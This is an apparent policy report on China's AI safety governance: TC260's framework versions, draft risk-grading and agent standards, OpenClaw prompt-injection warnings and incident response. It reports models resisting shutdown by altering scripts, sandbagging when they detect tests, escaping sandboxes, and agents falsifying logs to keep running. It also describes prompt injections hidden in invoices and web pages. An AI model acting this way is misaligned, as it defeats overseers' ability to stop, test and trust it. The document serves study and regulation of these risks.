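Officials can check whether a file has a label, but they can't tell from a model's ordinary output whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. They could instead require something they can check, such as a test report before release or notice of a serious incident within a fixed time. They could catch a company that didn't file the report as easily as one that left out a label. But the report, like the label on the Xiaohai videos, could meet the formal requirements and still do little for the people it should protect.

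Agreeing on a dangerous-capability test is harder than agreeing on a label. The result depends on which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how skilled the testers are, so a reassuring result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Someone also has to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. That decision matters more than the labelling committee's choice of letter size, where picking 4 percent or 5 percent made little difference.

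The CAC had an obvious interest in labels because they help it find rumours and the people who spread them. A frontier standard would give the CAC fewer results to point to, since success would mean that a rare disaster did not happen. It would also cost developers far more. The government can withdraw its support under pressure, as it did when it suspended the WAPI mandate.

The best reply is that testing methods may mature. TC260 has already turned something as vague as an acceptable chatbot answer into question banks and pass marks. Hacking ability would probably be the easiest frontier risk to test this way. A committee could specify a practice network, a set of tools and a time limit, and two laboratories could then run the same test to see whether a model breaks in. Loss of control would be even harder to test than help with biological weapons, which would have to be measured indirectly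 because nobody can safely carry out the last step of making a weapon.

Such tests would quickly become outdated as models improve, but the approach used for labelling could also address this. The mandatory standard sets the duty to label, while TC260 keeps the file-by-file details in practice guides that it can replace without going back to the SAC. A frontier standard could likewise require developers to run the tests in the latest guide.

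China also introduced its labelling rules before every part of them worked. It made the measurable part mandatory and told platforms to look for the rest, when some of them could hardly detect AI videos at all. It could do the same for frontier risk by starting with hacking tests and incident reports, so the regulator's lack of interest looks like the more important obstacle. Better tests could help with that too, because officials who had watched a Chinese model break into a realistic network would have a more concrete reason to want a standard.

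## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary for companies, but it is the best evidence of how much Chinese regulators care about frontier risk. TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024. The framework lists the risks of AI, pairs them with technical and administrative countermeasures, and advises developers and users. It has included severe risks from the start, but its descriptions of them have become much more concrete. The 2024 version treated loss of human control as a future possibility, while the 2026 version described models that had refused to shut down or had hidden their abilities from testers.

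### Three versions in three years

TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The framework's stated aim was to build consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers.

The committee worked on version 2.0 with the emergency response team CNCERT, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Lin (2025) adds in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research organisations and leading companies took part. The CAC guided the work on version 3.0, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the drafting bodies, both part of the CAC.

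| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Named drafters | TC260 | TC260 and CNCERT | TC260, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
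| Main additions | | Principles for grading risks and for trustworthy AI | An appendix on managing agent risks |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | A governing principle | Also a behaviour reported in existing models |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as a model that generates false information or a chip with a backdoor. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when a system causes damage in use. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. TC260 also classes loss of human control over AI as a derivative risk.

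In all three versions, TC260 first classifies the risks, then gives technical countermeasures for each class, and then proposes measures for government and industry. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* attributes most of the changes in the second version to the finer classification and the new grading principles.

### Weapons, open models and loss of control before 2026

Version 1.0 already covered most of what Western developers call frontier risk. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* reproduces the text, in which TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also mentioned automated tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. On loss of control, it wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take power from humans. Concordia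 AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called this a "substantial treatment" of frontier risks.

TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of their training sets and improve their ability to trace what customers ultimately use a system for, so that they can prevent weapons work. Its recommendations on loss of control were less specific, and were mostly for research and ethical principles.

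TC260 also suggested that the government register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a threshold, but did not say where to set it. Unlike the pass marks in GB/T 45654, this threshold would be based on capability. Two years later, the duty to file still depends on whether a service is open to the public.

Version 2.0 explained how AI models could spread weapons knowledge. Developers train models on very broad text that includes some weapons science, and a model that can also search for documents may find what its training left out. Extremists could then get help that existing weapons controls were meant to deny them.

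In version 2.0, TC260 also paid more attention to open models. Its main worry in 2024 had been that accidental flaws in a base model would spread to the products other companies build on it. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, pointed to TC260's concern in version 2.0 about deliberate abuse of open-source models.

TC260 also added a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It had previously listed loss of control among the ethical risks, next to AI's effects on employment and education. A principle applies to the whole document, so the change gave loss of control more prominence, but it added no pass-or-fail test for developers.

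### Self-improving AI

In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI is starting to speed up its own development, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which is then better at building the next one. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology might exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance.

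The preface contains no recommendations for developers on using AI to improve AI. Companies would mostly do this in their own laboratories, where the filing rules do not apply. The framework nominally covers this work through separate guidelines for research and development.

The principles in version 3.0 also mention risks to "human survival and development", and TC260 proposed studying internationally agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks. In the same passage, it called innovation the "first priority". Developers could therefore cite the framework as a reason to slow down, but officials could also cite it as a reason not to require them to.

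### Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown

Version 3.0 lists behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions among the inherent risks of models. TC260 wrote that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text describes three kinds of incident, which TC260 took from industry reports without naming the models:

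- After a user told a model to shut down, it altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To raise its test score, a model exploited a flaw in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into a real external system.

TC260 wrote that only a few models had shown the first two behaviours, but it expected the problem to grow as models become more autonomous. It said that people's ability to control and interrupt models was at stake, as was the validity of safety tests.

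The last of these is a problem for TC260's own standards, because GB/T 45654 assumes that a model's answers in an assessment are representative of its answers to the public. If a model can tell that it is being tested, a developer could report an excellent refusal rate and learn little about how the model behaves afterwards. Asking more questions wouldn't fix this, so testers would have to make the test harder to recognise, compare the results with behaviour in real use, or examine the model's internal workings.

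Shutdown is easier to turn into a requirement. A committee could specify a set of tasks, have testers order the model to stop partway through, and count how often it complies. This test would miss a model that complies only when it is being watched, but it would give a laboratory something to measure.

### Attacks by AI and attacks with AI

TC260 gave cybersecurity its own heading in version 3.0 and described three changes. AI lets attackers with little skill run complex operations with ordinary-language instructions, and they could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Defences that depend on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may stop working. An agent with a legitimate goal may decide on its own to attack a system that blocks that goal.

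With this last possibility, TC260 combined misuse and loss of control, which the earlier versions had mostly kept separate. An agent can do this kind of damage without a malicious user or a wish for power if it has network access, permission to run programs, and weak limits on how it may reach its goal. According to a second box in the text, advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks, got past the limits of the test environment, and connected to outside networks.

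The framework's account of computing infrastructure is more political. TC260 listed stolen model weights and faulty chips as risks, along with "certain countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A company that reads the list as a set of tasks has to work out for itself which risks it can address, such as theft of its weights, and which it has little control over, such as American export policy.

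### Open and closed models

In version 3.0, TC260 criticised both closed and open-source releases. The company behind a closed model designs the safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders have trouble auditing them. With an open-source model, anyone can remove or weaken the mechanisms, and the developer cannot update every copy if it later finds a flaw.

The problems with open models are more serious for frontier risk. A regulator can order the owner of a closed model to admit auditors, fix the model or take it offline, but nobody can recall an open one. This is a reason to test open models more thoroughly before release.

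The even-handed treatment suits Chinese policy. Many leading Chinese models are open, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that their developers promote them partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities are wary of closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. TC260 could hardly have called open release more dangerous without criticising an industry the government supports.

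Still, version 3.0 calls for stronger safety management of open-source ecosystems, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Developers were also starting to make their own decisions about open-source safety, as with the staged release of GLM-5.3 that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered that month.

### Agents and robots

TC260 divided the risks of agents into four groups. Suppose a company lets an agent use its email and bank account to pay suppliers.

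1. **Identity and permissions.** The company lets the agent approve payments of any size when it needs to approve only small ones. Someone who steals its login can then empty the account.
2. **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it.
3. **Use of tools.** The agent looks up a supplier's bank details through a plug-in that an attacker has altered, and gets a false account number.
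4. **Memory.** The agent stores the false number and uses it for every later payment, even after the company has replaced the plug-in.

A company can reduce most of these risks with ordinary security measures, such as spending limits and human approval of large payments. People can support these measures without agreeing on whether AI could one day take power, which may be why TC260 has moved faster on agents than on other frontier risks. The same measures would also restrict a much more capable agent pursuing its own goal, because an agent that cannot obtain new permissions has fewer ways to do harm.

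The framework's appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine pages of the Chinese edition, more than the entire chapter on technical countermeasures for all types of risk. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260 had prepared for this work with a 90-page research report, published earlier in 2026, that sorted the dangers of agents by capabilities such as perception and planning.

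Robots also have their own heading, "embodied intelligence". A robot may misread its surroundings because something blocks a sensor or someone feeds it a false signal. It may injure a person because the model controlling it makes a mistake. People may become emotionally dependent on a robot that cares for them. In a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, one machine's failure may spread to the others.

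In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) explained why TC260 had separated these categories. Earlier internet regulation dealt with real-world conduct that had moved online. With agents and robots, what begins in software can cause harm in the physical world. Regulators who check only what a model writes will miss much of this harm.

### How the framework grades risk

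Version 3.0 grades AI systems by the same three factors that TC260 introduced a year earlier: where a company uses the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. The same language model could therefore have a low grade when it recommends films and a high one when it controls part of a power grid. Companies and regulators are supposed to match their measures to the grade.

This grading method works well for products but less well for frontier models, because a newly trained model has no users and no fixed purpose, though it may already be able to break into networks. The number of users is also a poor guide to some severe risks. A model that can design pathogens may be more dangerous with fifty users than a shopping assistant is with fifty million. To grade such cases correctly, a grader would have to weight the model's abilities heavily, and the framework leaves that to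 judgement. TC260 is turning the principles into a separate five-level standard, which is still a draft.

### Instructions and aims

Much of the framework is not addressed to any particular actor. A government, a company and a university could all endorse the aim to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" without changing anything they do. The same is true of the calls to build international consensus or strengthen early warning.

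The parts meant for companies are easier to act on. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for model developers, those who build models into products, those who run the products, and users. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should include safety requirements at each stage from design to withdrawal from the market. They should also have internal rules and emergency procedures that let them detect, locate and deal with problems.

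Li Yangchun (李阳春) of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told the broadcaster that companies should assess themselves, an outside body should verify the results, and the regulator should review them and carry out spot checks. Li also said that testers should keep changing the content and scope of their tests as the technology develops.

That would be stricter than the filing test, where a developer can assess itself. It would also resemble graded protection, with the same danger that outside laboratories compete for customers by being convenient. Some of the tests it needs do not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei (王志伟) of the CAC's technical centre said in the same report that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. All three are easier to test for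 than deception.

A developer trying to follow version 3.0 could write an emergency plan, limit its agents' permissions and hire an outside tester, but would find it much harder to show that its model doesn't deceive evaluators. Companies that want to look compliant will probably start with written documents such as the emergency plan.

### A ruler for regulators

Wen, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave two reasons why companies might follow a voluntary text. Regulators can use it to assess companies, so a company is wise to assess itself against the text first. Customers may also trust companies more if they adopt its recommendations.

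The first reason is more convincing, because the CAC already used a voluntary standard this way against Alipay in 2018. Officials also have few other Chinese texts to consult on agents or loss of control.

But anyone could see Alipay's pre-ticked box, while most of the framework is too imprecise to check that easily. An official can ask whether a developer has an emergency plan or an outside test report, but can hardly measure whether its model is "under human control". The framework also does not give the regulator the legal power it needs to punish anyone. Wen's ruler is likely to work best in meetings where a company wants something from the regulator, such as a completed filing, and has little interest in arguing about the document's status.

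The appeal to trust is weaker for severe risks. A customer may prefer a bank whose AI agent asks for confirmation before sending money, but few people choose a chatbot because its developer tested whether it would help someone else make a pathogen.

### The Supreme People's Court opinion

The Supreme People's Court also issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, a week before TC260 released version 3.0. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) described the guidance as the court's first judicial document on the subject. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) reported that it covers deepfakes, price discrimination by algorithms and the division of fault in accidents with self-driving cars.

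The court chose fault-based liability for generative AI that exists only as software. A claimant must therefore establish that the provider was at fault, as well as showing harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The approach is harsher for robots and other AI with a physical body.

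When liability depends on fault, judges have a reason to consult standards as evidence of due care. The framework would be weaker evidence than a national standard such as GB/T 45654, because it ranks lower and sets fewer definite requirements.

The framework may help claimants most in showing that a harm was foreseeable. For example, a payment agent might send a company's savings to a criminal because its provider gave it unlimited permissions by default. The provider could hardly call this unforeseeable, since TC260 had named excessive permissions as a risk. It could still argue that TC260 never specified how much permission is excessive. How much weight judges give a voluntary text will probably depend on the first few contested cases.

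Liability is a poor tool for dealing with the worst outcomes. It applies only after a model has caused harm, and a developer whose model caused a disaster might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

### What the framework signals

Observers disagree about why TC260 keeps rewriting a non-binding document. Sheehan and Singer treat version 2.0 as a preview of the standards to come. Geopolitechs sees the framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without passing hard law. The framework can also look like a diplomatic document written largely for foreign readers.

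TC260's own work is good evidence for Sheehan and Singer's view. In January 2025 the committee published a plan for standards to implement version 1.0, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. SESEC also expected new Chinese standards to largely follow version 1.0. One week after releasing version 2.0, TC260 issued its practice guide on emergency response to AI incidents. Tang Ning (唐宁) of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that companies and users could develop shared practices into group standards, and later into industry and national ones.

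The record is less consistent on severe risks. TC260 warned about weapons and loss of control in September 2024, but the final GB/T 45654, released in April 2025, omitted its predecessor's passage on long-term risks. The emergency guide also leaves out loss of control. Timing may explain part of this, since public comment on GB/T 45654 had closed before version 1.0 appeared. But Concordia AI found that TC260 had still not updated its standards plan after version 2.0 when it set up WG9 in March 2026. The order was partly reversed for agents, as the SAC opened the mandatory agent standard in June 2026, three months before the framework gained its agent appendix. The framework seems to be a fairly good predictor of which subjects Chinese standards cover, but a much weaker predictor of how they treat the worst risks.

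Geopolitechs supported its view by pointing to the annual updates and to the CAC's role in organising the first release during National Cybersecurity Awareness Week. The CAC's own institutes also helped with version 3.0, which supports this view. But the CAC has issued binding rules on labelling and companion services since version 1.0, so it is willing to regulate when it knows what rules it wants. That suggests a slightly different explanation, which is that the CAC uses the framework for risks it takes seriously but does not yet know how to regulate.

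A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, with version 2.0 as one example, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

Plenty of evidence also points to a diplomatic purpose. TC260 published its own English translation of version 1.0, and the English part of version 3.0 is about 80 pages long. SESEC thought the first version was well suited to adoption abroad. An expert quoted by China Daily said that version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms. Version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China backs, as a platform for global governance.

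The release date is weaker evidence. TC260 has released every version during the same annual cybersecurity week, so it would probably have published Version 3.0 in mid-September even if Xi had not been due to meet President Trump shortly afterward. Concordia AI discussed the release in light of that meeting. The nine pages on managing agents look like material for Chinese companies and the people who write their standards, since foreign diplomats would not need them.

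China's leaders have started to use similar language. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi spoke of AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and of loss of control. In Chinese, the first phrase uses the same terms as two of the framework's risk classes. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand the term. That caution seems right for a speech, but the box in version 3.0 on deception and shutdown is more specific and describes the problems those researchers worry about. If Sheehan and Singer are right about where the framework leads, tests for both should start to appear in the drafts of TC260's AI safety working group.

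## Draft standards for risk grading and AI agents

TC260 turns the framework into requirements by writing separate standards on narrower subjects. In 2026 it published a draft standard for grading AI applications by risk and began work on several standards for agents. Chinese drafters have written fairly concrete requirements for an agent's permissions, its tools and its handling of hidden instructions, but have made much less progress on deception and loss of control.

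### The standards plan and WG9

In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan called the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0). It listed 24 existing and future standards and was open for comment until 21 February. SESEC says that TC260 matched the standards to the framework's headings, which cover three kinds of inherent risk and four kinds of application risk. A developer could look up a risk in the framework and find the standard that would eventually address it.

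TC260's plan included frontier risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), some standards on the use of AI for cyberattacks were already approved or in development, and TC260 intended to write new ones on loss of control, risk assessment, agents and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). It also proposed a guide to building guardrails, controls that block a system's unsafe actions, to protect against loss of control. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was drafting the guide. In March 2025, MIIT's technical committee published its own plan, which also covered agents and risk classification. The committee aimed to finish the standards in two to three years.

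Until March 2026, a TC260 group on emerging technologies handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. AI safety now has its own group, WG9. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which researches the dangers of advanced models. Concordia AI reported that the four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. None of them works for a company that sells models. MIIT and the police each have an institute in the leadership, which may reduce duplication between ministries. Some of these institutes also test products or certify testers, so they could gain work from the standards they help write.

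At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more conventional:

- grading AI applications by risk;
- assessing the maturity of companies' AI security capabilities;
- human-like companion services;
- agents;
- guardrails; and
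- data security and personal information.

Loss of control is not on the list by name, although the work on agents and guardrails could include it.

Concordia AI thought a revised standards plan might be among WG9's first priorities, because TC260 had already replaced the framework on which the plan was based. No revised plan seems to have appeared. WG9 reviewed progress on the system of standards on 18 July, according to Sina News' *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), but the article mentions no new version. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework two months later, so its published plan is now two versions behind. (Concordia AI has itself joined WG9, so its later reports on the group are partly a participant's account.)

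### The draft grading standard

On 15 July 2026, TC260 released a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. Developers and operators would use it to work out how risky their own applications are. The draft gives them a grading procedure, whereas the framework has only grading principles.

The company first classifies the application by three attributes, which China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) lists as follows:

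- **Scenario:** the sector and setting, such as finance, healthcare or education.
- **Task:** whether the application generates content, supports decisions or controls something autonomously.
- **Intelligence:** how capable and autonomous the system is.

The company then assesses how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The five risk levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. If the risks have different levels, the overall level is the highest of them.

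That last rule avoids a weakness in the filing test, which pools all the risks it covers. Under the draft, a company could not use an application's good privacy results to offset a serious danger to a payment system.

The deadline for comments was probably 13 September 2026, so comments have probably closed. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* (2026) both give 13 September 2027, and China Briefing suggests that TC260 left 14 months because it expected a lot of input from industry. But the 2026 date was exactly 60 days after the release, which is the usual minimum, and a 14-month consultation would use up most of the 18 months that SAMR's rules allow for a whole recommended standard.

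### Grading a bank's coding agent

Suppose a bank gives its programmers an agent that can write and run code, download software from the internet, and log in to the bank's payment system at night to repair faults.

The scenario is finance, but the task is harder to classify. Code is a kind of text, so the bank could call the task content generation, but an agent that changes a running payment system is much closer to autonomous control. The agent should also rate highly on intelligence, since it plans and carries out repairs without waiting for approval.

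The bank then assesses particular risks. The ratings below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes faulty code, which a programmer catches | High | Slight | General |
| A web page contains a hidden instruction, and the agent sends customer records to a stranger | Medium | Serious | Relatively serious |
| The agent shuts down the payment system while trying to repair it | Low | Very serious | Major |
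| The agent breaks into another company's network to get a file it needs | Very low | Very serious | Relatively serious |

The overall level is major, because of the third risk. An average would have hidden it.

The bank could lower the level by removing the agent's access to the payment system. The third risk would disappear, and the overall level would fall to "relatively serious". This is a good feature of the method because it gives the bank a reason to grant the agent fewer permissions.

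But the bank could also get the lower overall level by changing one word in the table. If it rates the probability of a payment shutdown as "very low", the same rating as the break-in, the agent keeps its access.

### What the method leaves to judgement

Probability is the easiest rating to dispute. A bank has years of data on card fraud, but perhaps only a few months' experience with coding agents and none with a model released last week. Zhao Jingwu (赵精武, 2026) argues in the Legal Daily commentary *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that agents bring new types of security risk as well as more of the old ones. If so, past incidents are a poor guide to how often the new types will occur.

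The difficulty is worst for frontier risks, which are severe and have few precedents. A company can honestly rate one as very improbable, which lowers its risk level. The strictest-result rule does not help, because the company applies it only after lowering the level. A regulator could fix this by setting a minimum level for certain outcomes, such as an agent attacking an outside network, however unlikely the company thinks they are.

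The company also has to decide what counts as a single application. The bank could treat the programming assistant and the night repair service as two applications, although both run on the same agent. Only the repair service would then be rated major, even if someone who took over the assistant could use it to reach the payment system.

Companies would do this grading themselves. Under graded protection, experts and the police examine the level a company has chosen. A similar check on AI applications would probably require rules from a regulator.

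The draft grades the application, and the underlying model affects the grade mainly through the intelligence attribute. A second bank that used the same model only to suggest code to programmers could reasonably arrive at a lower level. Like the framework's method, this approach suits products better than new models, which have no level until someone builds them into an application.

The focus on applications could help frontier safety by covering agents that laboratories use internally. The filing rules exempt in-house use, but the draft is for developers and operators of AI applications generally. A laboratory that uses an agent to help with its own research is arguably operating an application, so it could grade the agent under the draft long before any public launch, though it is less clear that anyone would ask it to.

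Upgrades are another problem. If the developer replaces the model behind the bank's agent with a more capable one, the risk may rise a great deal even though the bank's scenario and task stay the same. The bank can grade the upgraded agent properly only if the developer tells it what the new model can do.

A risk level also has little effect until another document attaches duties to it. In July, WG9 voted on moving six guidance documents to public comment, covering AI in finance, health, education, broadcasting, emergency management and government. The finance document could, for example, require human approval for any action a "major" application takes on a payment system.

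The CAC could also use the levels in its filing process. Zhao reports that China's new five-year plan for digital technology calls for risk assessments in important fields and for better assessment and filing of agents. If a higher level meant a longer filing, companies would take grading much more seriously, but they would also have a stronger reason to grade themselves too low.

### OpenClaw and the first warnings

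OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers or on a cloud service. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database carried a warning that some versions posed relatively high security risks.

CNCERT followed in mid-March with a more specific warning about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on web pages made the agent leak data. It also described malicious plug-ins and cases where the agent misunderstood what its user wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after a Chinese nickname for running OpenClaw. The phrase got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

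TC260 then released a draft practice guide for users that covers installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw, with advice on choosing a cloud service. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. The AIIA, which had collected agent safety commitments from 13 companies in early February, tested cloud providers.

Concordia AI notes that Chinese drafters were already writing a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, before the OpenClaw episode. It expected the episode to speed this work up considerably. TC260's 90-page report on agents came soon afterwards. According to Concordia AI, the committee identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Those six include standards on testing agents, on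 how agents work together and on grading their applications.

### From concerns to tests

On 10 June 2026, CAICT and Xinhua's website, with other organisations, published a guide that turns general concerns into requirements. Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes requirements for each stage of an assistant's work. The first three rows below come from the guide and the last from TC260's report. The tests illustrate how a laboratory might check each requirement.

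| Concern | Requirement or proposed measure | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Defend against prompt injection | Put an instruction in a document and see whether the agent follows it |
| Excessive permissions | Route tools through a gateway and allow only the minimum access | Ask the agent to use a tool it has no permission for |
| Corrupted memory | Separate sessions, encrypt stored data and prevent tampering | Alter a stored record and see whether the system detects it |
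| Loss of human control | Limit the agent's autonomy and provide a way to intervene | Order the agent to stop halfway through a task |

A laboratory could run simple versions of all four tests today. The permission and memory tests mostly check the software around the model, which behaves much the same whether or not anyone is testing it. The tests for hidden instructions and for stopping depend more on the model itself, which may behave differently in real use than it does in testing.

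The guide also has five levels, L1 to L5, but they rise with how well an assistant is protected, while the levels in TC260's draft rise with how dangerous an application is. A bank, for example, could use both scales to choose a better-protected assistant for a riskier job. For finance, the guide requires human review of every operation on funds.

The guide is voluntary and partly commercial. It stresses the need for authoritative sources of knowledge, and in its article Xinhua recommends its own material as such a source.

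Standards that help agents work together have moved faster than those on safety. In June 2026 SAMR announced seven national standards on connecting agents, which cover identity codes, how agents find one another and how they call tools (赵, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). Companies have a commercial reason to adopt them because they can reuse standard components and bring products to market sooner. The standards also help with safety, since an investigator can trace an agent that has a registered identity. Security requirements for these connections came later and were still a draft at the end of July, when MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reported on them.

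### The mandatory agent standard

The mandatory standard on agents would have much more force than these. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) calls it the world's first mandatory standard on agent safety. It is supposed to turn broad policy limits into requirements that laboratories can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market entry. The article says the main dangers are leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and agents that depart from the user's intentions.

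One objection to the project had been that nobody agreed on what an agent was. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, officially defined an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Companies will still argue about whether products with only some of these abilities count as agents.

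The mandatory standard will cover agents offered to the public. It would probably not cover the bank's coding agent, because only employees use it, but it would cover an assistant that makes payments for the bank's customers. An AI developer's most capable internal agents would also fall outside the standard.

China Mobile, one of the three drafting bodies, has already published a set of possible tests. In *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose 55 measures under four headings, with methods including static checks, dynamic tests and attack-and-defence exercises. They submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. China is also leading work on a proposed international standard for governing generative AI, aimed at systemic risks, according to People's Daily Online's *世界初の生成AIガバナンス推進の国際標準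　中国が先頭に立ち提案* (2026).

In its notice, the SAC gave the drafters of the mandatory standard 18 months, so they should finish by late December 2027. Because agents will have changed a great deal by then, the drafters could leave the detailed tests to practice guides, as TC260 did for labelling.

### When an agent causes an incident

TC260's September 2025 practice guide on emergency response covers what a provider should do after an incident. The provider assigns the incident to one of four severity tiers based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives examples of the top two tiers.

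| Tier | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

If the coding agent sent millions of customers' records to a stranger, the incident would probably be in tier 2. Under the guide, which is written for AI service providers, the provider would activate its response plan, perhaps suspend the service or retrain the model, notify the regulator and review what happened. It should also have held drills beforehand.

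The guide works less well for early warnings of frontier risk. Suppose a developer finds during a test that its agent has disabled a shutdown command, and an engineer stops the agent before it does any damage. The incident might get the lowest tier or none at all, because no service failed, no data leaked and nobody lost money. Yet regulators would learn more from it about loss of control than from another data leak. TC260 could add a category for dangerous behaviour that caused no harm, much as airlines report near misses.

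The guide treats a model sharing hacking techniques as a content security incident. This gives providers a reason to watch for one kind of dangerous misuse, but the guide groups the problem with forbidden text and does not address how capable the model could be as an attacker.

### Speed and depth

TC260 and the SAC can move quickly. The SAC decided to open a mandatory agent standard less than five months after MIIT first warned about OpenClaw. Work on loss of control has been much slower. TC260 named it as a risk in September 2024 and planned a standard on it in January 2025, but does not seem to have published a draft since.

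OpenClaw was a popular product with known flaws, and cybersecurity agencies already knew how to deal with bad plug-ins and excessive permissions. A ministry could therefore warn the public about it without settling any difficult scientific question.

Lack of expertise is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because organisations leading the drafting have studied loss of control themselves. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou runs, tested whether agents would copy themselves when their computing resources came under pressure. More than half of the 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication. Researchers from China Mobile and a Beijing university tested ten models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and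 hid errors to keep running.

These are research results, and a standard needs tests that give the same results in different laboratories. The researchers designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Another Chinese team, at Fudan University, found that more capable agents learned to disguise their actions, which would make a fixed test less reliable as models improve.

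Even so, WG9 could start by requiring developers of the most capable agents to run a few such tests, keep the logs where the agent can't change them, and report the results. That would not prove that an agent is safe, but it would give regulators more information than the current filing does. The mandatory agent standard is the most obvious place for this requirement, although it covers only public services and so would leave out the internal agents that developers may worry about most.

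## Safety commitments and tests run by industry alliances

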